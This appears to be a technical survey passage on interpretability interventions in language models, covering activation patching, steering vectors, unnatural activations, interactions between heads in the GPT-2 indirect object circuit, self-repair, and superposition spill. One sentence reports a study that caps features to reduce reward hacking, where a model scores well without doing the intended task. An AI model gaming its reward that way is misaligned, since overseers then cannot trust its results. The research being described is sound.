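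Li and Janson tried a third way of corrupting factual prompts, replacing the subject's tokens with an optimal constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while under noise no five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore made the difference between layers less clear here, although it had produced the sharper peak in Zhang and Nanda's test of MLP blocks.

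### Adding a direction or setting a feature

Steering leaves the existing activation in place and adds something to it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, give the usual recipe for the direction, a difference of means:

v = (average of h over prompts with the property) − (average of h over prompts without it)

The model then runs with h + λv at every token position. The vector v includes all the average differences between the two sets of prompts. If the prompts about poisons are all questions and the others are all statements, v also pushes the model towards treating its input as a question. If steering works, the direction is sufficient to cause the behaviour, but the model may not use it without the intervention. The result depends on λ, so researchers usually test a range of strengths.

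Steering adds the same amount everywhere, even where the feature is already strong. Fixing the feature at one level prevents this but erases differences between inputs along the feature's direction. Scaling keeps those differences and has no effect where the feature is absent, but a large multiplier can produce values far above normal. A cap lowers the feature only where it exceeds a limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a cap against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. It argues that a cap disturbs the model less overall because it leaves many activations unchanged.

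### Activations that no input produces

All these methods can put a model into a state that no text would cause. For example, when a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the average of the seven is the centre, which represents no day. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model towards predicting numbers from a chosen distribution, and found that predictions ended up much further from the target when steering followed a straight line than when it followed the curve on which the natural activations lie.

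Mishra and colleagues prove, under assumptions that fit common models, that a steered activation almost certainly matches no prompt's activation exactly. They also searched for matching prompts in three models and found none. This is a reason not to assume that a user could get the same behaviour with the right prompt. But the theorem covers only exact matches, and because prompts are countable while activations vary continuously, even a tiny, harmless change to an activation would almost certainly make it match no prompt's activation.

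*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a departure from natural activations matters. It first shows that combining values from natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes rules this out.

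Grant and colleagues then tested three methods in Llama-based models: adding a difference of means, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping values along learned directions. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

A departure is harmless if it does not change what later layers compute. If the next layer multiplies h by a matrix W, adding any vector δ with Wδ = 0 leaves the result unchanged. If a later layer uses only the sign of a number, raising it from 2 to 9 has no effect. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being made. Adding δ can change the contributions of individual weights even though their sum stays the same, which would mislead someone studying those weights.

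Harmful departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. In their example, three neurons read four numbers, and the network answers A if the neurons' values add up to more than zero and B otherwise. One of the neurons computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The neuron is 0 on all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference of the two means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the neuron to 0.5 and leaves the other two neurons at 0. The answer changes to A, as the researcher predicted, but through a neuron that is inactive on the natural activations for A.

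As a control, Grant and colleagues move the altered vector to the nearest point between the natural A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The answer returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural value caused the change. The control doesn't test this cleanly, because that point is the average of the two A vectors and the network answers B there, so it isn't a typical A activation either. The control also cancels the change to the second B vector, which had gone through a neuron that A does use.

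The damage may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a number v that represents the context. After the intervention, the network answers A when v is below 0.75 and C when v is above it. Without the intervention, no v below 1 would produce C. A researcher who tested only v = 0.5 would see only the intended effect, but at v = 0.9 the intervention would cause a wrong answer.

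Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to swap. It adds a training penalty for the distance between the altered activation and an average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In a small artificial task, the penalty used alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training. They acknowledge that the penalty also suppresses harmless departures from natural activations, and that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

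Zero ablation and ready-made steering vectors have no such training step. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a method that could help in these cases. It trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on a language model's activations, then uses it to bring steered activations back towards natural ones.

### When the replacement causes the side effect

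Suppose the invented neuron's value z lies between 2 and 8 on all ordinary text. A later neuron computes max(0, 1 − z), and its outgoing vector lowers the scores of good chess moves. This later neuron is always 0 on ordinary text, but setting z to 0 raises it to 1, and the model plays worse chess. This would happen even if nothing in the model used the first neuron's response to chess. The result would look like evidence of a shared component, although the unnatural value of z caused it.

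To check for this, the researcher can set z to 2, a value it takes on texts about neither poisons nor chess. The logit difference on the death cap question still falls, from 4 to 2. If the model's chess recovers, the value 0 caused the decline. If it stays worse, the model's chess probably does depend on the neuron.

In a real model, keeping one activation within its usual range isn't enough, because it may still form an unnatural combination with the others. Two checks help: repeating the test with values from several real inputs, and looking for later neurons that become active only after the intervention. Grant and colleagues suggest a check like the second, as well as testing in varied contexts, though nobody can test every context. Steering can be compared with a push of the same size in a random direction. If the random push harms the model's chess just as much, the harm probably comes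 from the size of the push and not from the concept that steering was meant to add.

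## Why the effects of single patches do not add up

The measured effect of changing one component depends on the replacement value and on the other components' activations at the time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of the dependence on other components and shows that a standard patching score already includes it.

### Four runs and two effects

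A component can have its clean or its corrupted value, and the rest of the model can run on the clean or the corrupted prompt. This gives four runs:

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | Clean run | Noised run |
| Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | Denoised run | Corrupted run |

Let Y be the logit difference in each run. Noising compares the two runs in the top row, and denoising compares the two in the bottom row:

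natural indirect effect = Y(clean) − Y(noised)

pure indirect effect = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)

interaction = natural indirect effect − pure indirect effect

Noising therefore measures the pure effect plus the interaction, while denoising measures only the pure effect. The terms come from mediation analysis, but papers use them differently because the natural indirect effect was originally defined as the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure.

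The AND and OR circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda, in which component C reads from A and B, are the extreme cases. Let Y be 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 otherwise. In the OR circuit, Y is 1 in every run except the corrupted one, so A has a natural effect of 0, a pure effect of 1 and an interaction of −1. In the AND circuit, Y is 1 only in the clean run, so A has a natural effect of 1, a pure effect of 0 and an interaction of +1.

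Heads in GPT-2 small fall between these extremes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head on 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts, where the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. Denoising head 9.9, one of the three name movers, raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281:

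2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

This head's measured effect is almost nine tenths smaller when the rest of the model has the clean prompt than when it has the corrupted one. Head 9.6, another name mover, has a pure effect of 1.085, the second highest of all 144 heads, but its natural effect is −0.473, which ranks 142nd. A researcher who only noised head 9.6 would conclude that it harms the task.

In a transformer, the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier components past the patched component, whose own output is added to them. Later layers compute from this sum. If those layers are nonlinear, the effect of changing one part of the sum depends on the rest, so the effects of single patches do not add up.

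### When the interaction disappears

Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses the component. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H contains the second derivatives of Y with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. These derivatives measure how much the effect of moving in one direction changes as the stream moves in another.

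Suppose the component and its bypass each carry a single number, m and b, and later layers multiply them. In the clean run m = 3 and b = 2, and in the corrupted run both are 1. The natural effect is 6 − 2 = 4 and the pure effect is 3 − 1 = 2, so the interaction is 4 − 2 = 2. The formula also gives 2, because m changes by 2, b changes by 1, and the mixed second derivative of m × b is 1. If later layers added the numbers instead, both effects would be 2 and the interaction would be zero.

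The interaction is therefore zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if their effects on the output add, as they do in a linear network. It is also small when the prompts are close. Halving the changes in the component and its bypass between prompts cuts the interaction to about a quarter, provided the second derivatives stay about the same.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They ranked all the heads in a model by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order is identical.

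| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, with the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
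| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are, but similar wording is only a rough guide. The greater-than prompts differ only in the last two digits of one year, such as 1745 and 1701, and the rankings still disagree. The formula depends on how far the activations move and how nonlinear the later layers are, and neither can be determined from the text of the prompts.

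Choosing very similar prompts to avoid interaction can hide components of the circuit. If the two versions of the sentence differ only in having the names swapped, both repeat a name, and all four of the circuit's induction heads rank outside the top 26 under noising. One of these heads ranks second when unrelated names are used instead.

Interaction is also mostly absent from some of the models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from hand-written programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was zero to within 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. A method that ranks components by the effects of single patches could do well on these models and still fail on a trained language model.

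### The heads of the indirect object circuit

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified fall into seven groups. Three produce the signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on to the name movers. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a previous token head records at "went" that the word before it was "John". At the second "John", an induction head uses this record, while a duplicate token head attends directly to the first "John". Both signal that the name is repeated and indicate where it first appeared.

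The table gives one example from each group, with the effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured.

| Group | Heads | What they do | Example | Pure effect | Interaction | Natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark a token with the one before it | 2.2 | −0.008 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Find an earlier copy of the same name | 3.0 | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
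| Induction | 4 | Find the same copy through the marks | 5.5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer attention away from the repeated name | 7.9 | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output | 9.9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | 10.7 | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names, mainly when the name movers are missing | 10.10 | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |

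The first three groups have almost no pure effect. Denoising one of these heads adds the signal that a name is repeated to a sentence that contains neither Mary nor John, where the name movers cannot use it. All nine heads rank among the top 26 by natural effect, but only head 5.5 does by pure effect, in 19th place.

Noising underrates a different part of the circuit. Four of the backup heads, which behave much like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by natural effect. Neither ranking alone would recover the circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled. The averages also hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 heads, the pure effect varies between prompts by more than its average size.

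### Removing groups of heads

When a researcher patches two components together, a second kind of interaction appears, this time between the components:

effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

A larger group has an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on, so the individual scores don't determine the group's combined effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads from GPT-2 small by giving them their values from the prompt with unrelated names. Removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Simple addition predicts a drop of 6.19 for all 144, but the actual drop was 3.68, less than for the circuit alone. The cross-interaction of −2.52 accounts for the gap, apart from a rounding error of 0.01:

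4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, since removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been removed, removing these heads as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, because without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit.

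A simpler cause of negative cross-interaction between two heads is that one depends on signals from the other. Each S-inhibition head depends on signals from the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. Removing induction head 5.5 does damage of 1.08, and removing S-inhibition head 8.6 does damage of 1.21. Removing both does damage of about 1.79 instead of 2.30, because adding the separate effects counts the shared damage twice. All 36 such pairs follow this pattern.

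Components that do overlapping work behave in the opposite way. In the greater-than task, removing the second MLP block of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374 and removing the third lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum, because each block had partly compensated when only the other was removed.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with those heads removed, they found other heads that now affected the output directly, and labelled the eight strongest as backups.

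In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs after this removal lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, which confirms that their response was partly compensating for the missing name movers. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals.

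However, the eight heads do not all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, as expected of a backup head. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. The sign of a head's own interaction did not predict which heads would respond to the removal.

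This kind of compensation, which researchers call self-repair, also occurs outside the indirect object task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the outputs of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

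Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected, so removing the head raised the right token's logit.

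Part of the repair happens without any backups, because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head increases the remaining contributions by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, a figure they consider rough.

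Effects also fail to add up because some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head has written. If a head adds x and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the output changes by only 0.3x. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation, and that the model isn't reacting to damage because the cancellation was already present before the ablation.

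Their test used true-or-false questions in four models. They identified one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict, and varied the strength λ of that signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). For each later direction they fitted a line:

contribution to the verdict = c + γλ

A direction with a negative γ works against the signal. The contributions changed steadily, whereas the contribution of a component that switches on only when the signal fails would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. Of the 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and chose directions whose weights are linked to words for truth and falsehood,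 so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on the indirect object task. They removed enough heads to cut the direct contribution to the logit difference by 0.5. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly higher than before. In the model with 12 billion, it still fell by 0.38. One reason is that the small model has heads that normally lower the right answer's score by about 1.1, and they lower it less when the signal weakens. The corresponding heads in the large model lower it by only 0.2, so weakening their effect can restore little. A small model's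 tolerance of an edit is therefore weak evidence that a large model will tolerate it.

### Reading the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for measuring the interaction and using it as a diagnostic rather than removing it, even though it distorts both rankings. A large interaction is a warning that a component's score depends on the choice of prompts, or that a ranking by single patches will miss something. The sign is also informative, since in the indirect object circuit it is negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that supply them with signals.

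The sign of an interaction is a limited guide. The negative name movers and the duplicate token heads both have positive interactions, although the first group harms the task and the second supports it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the values because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each head does. In a model where several mechanisms share the same components, a single interaction value would mix several relationships.

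Finding every interaction would require testing every combination of heads. The 26 circuit heads alone have 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and the full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³. Wang and colleagues met this problem when they checked whether their circuit was complete, meaning that removing any set of its heads would affect the circuit and the whole model in the same way. The circuit seemed complete when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they added heads to the set one at a time to maximize the mismatch, they found cases where the circuit's logit difference and the model's were 3.09 apart, 87% of the model's normal logit difference.

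Gong and colleagues offer a search that needs less compute when researchers already know part of a circuit. They remove that part, then measure how much each remaining head's effect grows. The number of runs rises only in proportion to the number of heads. Their score ranked a randomly chosen head from the eight documented backups above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that tested only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until something else is removed. The method was much less good at predicting repair in general. Across four kinds of mechanism, its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

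### Edits that combine several changes

A component that looks harmless to change may matter once another component has changed. Suppose the invented neuron for poisons and chess has a near-duplicate, and the model's chess ability depends on whichever of the two has the larger value. Switching off either neuron alone leaves that ability intact, so a developer who tests them one at a time finds no side effect. But if the developer then switches off both to suppress the advice on poisons, the model can no longer play chess well.

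Testing heads separately can also overstate the harm of removing them together, as it does for two heads in the same chain. An effect can even change sign. Removing head 11.2 from the intact GPT-2 small raises the logit difference by 0.36, which looks like an improvement, but removing it after the name movers are gone lowers the logit difference by 0.24.

Steering has a similar problem. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier findings that adding several steering vectors at one layer can be destructive, and that adding them at separate layers works better. But *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that vectors at different layers can compound each other's disruption, so they still need to be tested together.

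Developers have to measure side effects on the combined edit, in the model that people will use. This is much faster than searching for interactions, because a run with 50 changes takes about as long as a run with one. The number of combinations is a problem only while the developer is still choosing what to change, when ten candidate changes allow 1,023 different edits. A developer who adds another change later also has to repeat the tests, because the earlier ones used a model in which the newly changed component still had its normal value.

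## How overlapping directions spread one edit over several concepts

Interactions between components make the effects of an edit hard to predict, but an edit can spread to other concepts even without them. If a model represents concepts as directions and those directions overlap, moving an activation along one also moves it some way along the others.

### What a push does to other features

Let each feature i have a direction dᵢ of length 1, and suppose that later components read feature j by projecting the activation vector h onto dⱼ. The resulting number, h · dⱼ, is the feature's reading. If a researcher adds a times dᵢ to the activation, the reading of feature j becomes

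(h + a dᵢ) · dⱼ = h · dⱼ + a (dᵢ · dⱼ)

so it changes by a(dᵢ · dⱼ). The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, so the reading of the target feature changes by a. For any other feature, the change is a times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is zero only if they are perpendicular. This unwanted change is a form of interference, and it is called spill below.

Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose a tiny model uses two neurons to represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

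poisons = (1, 0), chess = (−0.5, 0.87), opera = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. A push of 2 along the poisons direction therefore raises the poisons reading by 2 and lowers the chess and opera readings by 1 each, so steering this model towards poisons also steers it away from chess and opera.

Switching off a neuron can do similar damage. When a text is only about chess, at strength 1, the activation is the chess direction itself, and the readings are as follows:

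| | Poisons | Chess | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| With the first neuron at zero | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The first neuron lies exactly along the poisons direction, so it is the obvious one to switch off. Switching it off removes a quarter of the chess reading, even though the text doesn't mention poisons. The formula gives the same result, because moving the first neuron from −0.5 to 0 pushes the activations 0.5 along the poisons direction, which changes the chess reading by −0.25.

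Two features can also share neurons without overlapping. If the direction for poisons were (0.71, 0.71) and the direction for chess were (0.71, −0.71), the two would be perpendicular, and a push along one would not change the reading along the other. But zeroing the first neuron would still halve the reading of whichever feature was present. Editing along a direction can therefore be more specific than editing a neuron, if the directions are close to perpendicular.

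### Why a network would accept the overlap

Overlap causes errors even without an edit, so it needs an explanation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the shorter activation vector, and each column of W is one feature's direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b holds one constant per feature. Each feature is absent from most inputs in some experiments and from only a few in others. When it is present, its value lies between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

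In one experiment, each network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

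The three directions at 120 degrees show why overlap is worthwhile when features are rare. If an input contains both poisons and chess at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.5, so the network gets both wrong. If each of the three features occurs in half of all inputs, independently of the others, 57% of the inputs that contain any of them contain at least two. If each occurs in 5% of inputs, that share falls to 5%. The overlap then rarely causes errors, whereas a network that dropped opera would do worse every time opera came up.

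ReLU also removes negative interference. When only chess is present, the false readings for poisons and opera are both −0.5, and ReLU turns them into zero. Elhage and colleagues show that without ReLU, representing more features than there are dimensions never helps, because nothing removes the interference. In a pentagon, each direction has a positive overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours, so ReLU alone doesn't remove those false readings. Setting b to −0.31 would cancel them but also lower the true readings, and the trained networks made up for this with slightly longer directions.

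An edit can easily get past this filter, because the threshold only has to remove interference from features with values of up to 1. A push of 5 along one direction in the pentagon raises the neighbours' readings by about 1.5, far above the threshold. The filter also doesn't protect the readings of features that are already present. In the example with three features, pushing by 2 along the poisons direction during a text about chess lowers the chess reading from 1 to 0. Pushing by −2 to suppress poisons raises the chess reading to 2 and gives opera, which isn't in the text, a reading of 0.5.

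*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy network with equally important features, describes a partial phase in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. Overlap is therefore a compromise between representing more features and representing them accurately, and a model's training data and size affect the balance.

Which features overlap also depends on the data. In the toy networks, features that occurred together got perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, since the overlap between them caused almost no error. If language models follow this pattern, an edit aimed at poisons may have its largest side effects on concepts that rarely appear in texts about poisons, which a developer is least likely to check. Elhage and colleagues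 caution that it is very unclear how much of the toy networks' behaviour carries over to real ones.

### The size of the spill in a large model

Real models have far more than two dimensions. In d dimensions, the squared dot product of two random vectors of length 1 averages 1/d, so a typical overlap is about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, a common width for models with about 8 billion parameters, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. A push of 10 along one feature's direction then changes the reading of a typical other feature by only about 0.16.

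But there may be a great many other features. If the model represents 16d of them, or 65,536, the expected sum of the squared changes to all the others is

a² × (16d − 1)/d ≈ 16a²

The summed squared spill is thus about 16 times the squared push. Arranging the directions carefully instead of at random would reduce it only slightly. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses the Welch bound, which sets a minimum for the average squared overlap. For N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the bound implies that the average feature's summed squared spill is at least (N/d − 1)a². With 16d features, this minimum is 15a², compared with about 16a² for random directions.

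The total may overstate the damage. The activation itself has moved only a distance of a, but the sum counts that movement once for every feature whose direction overlaps with it. The effect on behaviour depends on how many features change enough to affect later components. Suppose that absent features have readings of about 0 and that readings below 0.5 have no effect on later components. With a push of 10, an absent feature crosses this threshold only if its overlap is above 0.05, and about 45 of the 65,535 others would have such an overlap by chance. With a push of 20, an overlap of 0.025 is enough, and about 3,600 features would cross. Doubling the push falsely activates about 80 times as many features, so a developer who finds few side effects at one strength can't assume that a somewhat stronger push will also be safe.

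These estimates assume that every direction has the same length, that later components read each feature along its own direction, and that the directions are random. Measured directions aren't random. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85.5% of the overlaps between learned feature directions were below 0.1 in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. For random directions, the figure would be about 98%, and almost no pairs would overlap by more than 0.4, but many pairs in the model do. Editing one feature therefore probably affects mainly the features whose directions overlap most with its own, rather than affecting all features slightly.

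Widening a model may help least with the features that have the worst interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that when a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, the overlaps between strongly represented features shrink roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, while weakly represented features can keep large overlaps.

### Steering with an unrelated feature

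Gong, Lai and colleagues tested the formula's main prediction, that pushing along one feature's direction should make the model express another feature whose direction overlaps with it, even if the two features are unrelated. They used Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, and took the directions from existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These SAEs each rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of 32,768.

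To find unrelated pairs, they had a language model write a short description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. They clustered the features by how similar their descriptions were, and paired each target feature only with those from other clusters. They repeated this with four similarity cut-offs, from 0.40 down to 0.15. For each target, they then sampled steering features from five ranges of overlap, from 0–0.1 up to 0.4–1. This gave 180 targets with about 2,700 steering features in Pythia-70M, and 480 targets with about 7,200 in GPT-2 small.

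The test sentences were unfinished, such as "In the next week, we will go to", and a word linked to the target feature could complete them. The team steered along the other feature and measured whether the predicted next words moved closer to the target's vocabulary. In one case, the target was a feature for geographical locations, and steering Pythia-70M along a feature for surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and that of "London" by 1.2. Berlin and London are also surnames, so the two features may be more closely related than their descriptions suggest.

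In both models, the effect on the target grew with the overlap at all four cut-offs. The team used steering along random features as a baseline. Overlap still predicted the effect in regressions that controlled for how similar the two descriptions were and which part of the layer was steered. A second measure, the total probability of the target's own words, showed the same trend.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. For each sentence, the team tried strengths between −20 and 20 and kept the one that moved the output furthest towards the target. Because the range includes both signs, even a random direction will usually move the output somewhat towards the target, so the comparison with random features is more informative than the scores themselves. The scores measure how much steering a feature can affect another concept at the most effective strength. A developer steering at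 one fixed strength for another purpose would usually see a smaller effect.

The effects were also about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M. Many of the targets in GPT-2 small hardly responded even to a push along their own direction, and excluding them reduced the gap to a factor of about ten. A smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, a more recent model with about 2 billion parameters, gave effects between those of the other two.

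The pairs may also have been related. The team asked two language models to look for hidden links in 459,229 pairs with high overlap and dissimilar descriptions, and at least one model found a plausible link in 27.7% of them. Some of these links came from shared word forms, such as playing cards and an economist called Card. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini compared a pair with high overlap to a pair with low overlap and equally dissimilar descriptions, and picked the pair with high overlap as more closely related 64.3% of the time. Some apparent spill between unrelated concepts may therefore reflect associations that the descriptions didn't capture.

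The same team also edited single neurons. They counted how many clusters of features each neuron was strongly connected to, then multiplied its value by factors between 0 and 20. Editing neurons connected to more clusters generally shifted the output more, as the formula suggests, because they contribute to many directions. A few neurons were connected to more than 500 clusters. Amplifying these had an exceptionally large effect, but switching them off had less effect than switching off neurons with fewer connections. Amplification had the larger effect partly because multiplying a value by 20 moves it 19 times as far as setting it to zero. That doesn't explain why switching these neurons off did so little, and this result makes the number of concepts linked to a neuron a poor guide to the damage from ablation.

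The team also steered with a gradient instead of an SAE direction, computing it from the word that most strongly activated the steering feature. The effects were about ten times as large, but nearly the same at every level of overlap. The target's own gradient even worked less well than those of the interfering features. The team suggests that the gradients are not tied to the overlaps between SAE directions. This is compatible with the formula, which depends on the vector added, not on the feature it came from. But it means that overlaps between SAE features can't predict the side effects of steering vectors made in another way.

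### Overlap as a predictor in larger models

Evidence from larger models supports part of this account. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) steered models towards refusing harmful requests, one SAE feature at a time, and recorded the smallest push that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with close neighbours needed smaller pushes. The rank correlation between the neighbours' closeness and the size of the push reached −0.55 in a layer of Gemma-2-9B and was −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. Khan and colleagues attribute this to spill: pushing along one feature also activates its neighbours, which add to the effect if they promote refusal too.

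Spill can therefore contribute to the target effect. When it does, a successful edit is weak evidence that the feature named in its label caused that effect. The experiment did not measure side effects, and the relationship disappeared in the deepest layer tested in the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B.

Spread itself was the subject of Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. Duan's account starts from a more general version of the formula. If φⱼ(h) is the value of feature j in a later layer, a small push along dᵢ changes it by approximately

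a ∇φⱼ(h) · dᵢ

where the gradient ∇φⱼ(h) has taken the place of dⱼ. Unlike dⱼ, it depends on h, so the same push can spill onto different features in different texts.

Duan pushed along 300 features in each of four models and counted how many later features changed by more than a set amount. In GPT-2 small, pushing along features with closer neighbours changed more later features, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, predictions from the geometry of the SAE alone were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.09. The best single predictor there was how strongly a direction acts on the logits. This was also the best single predictor in Llama-3.1-8B, though geometry was informative too. The geometric measures included the lengths of the directions as well as their angles. A longer direction means a larger push, so not all of these measures' success is evidence about overlap.

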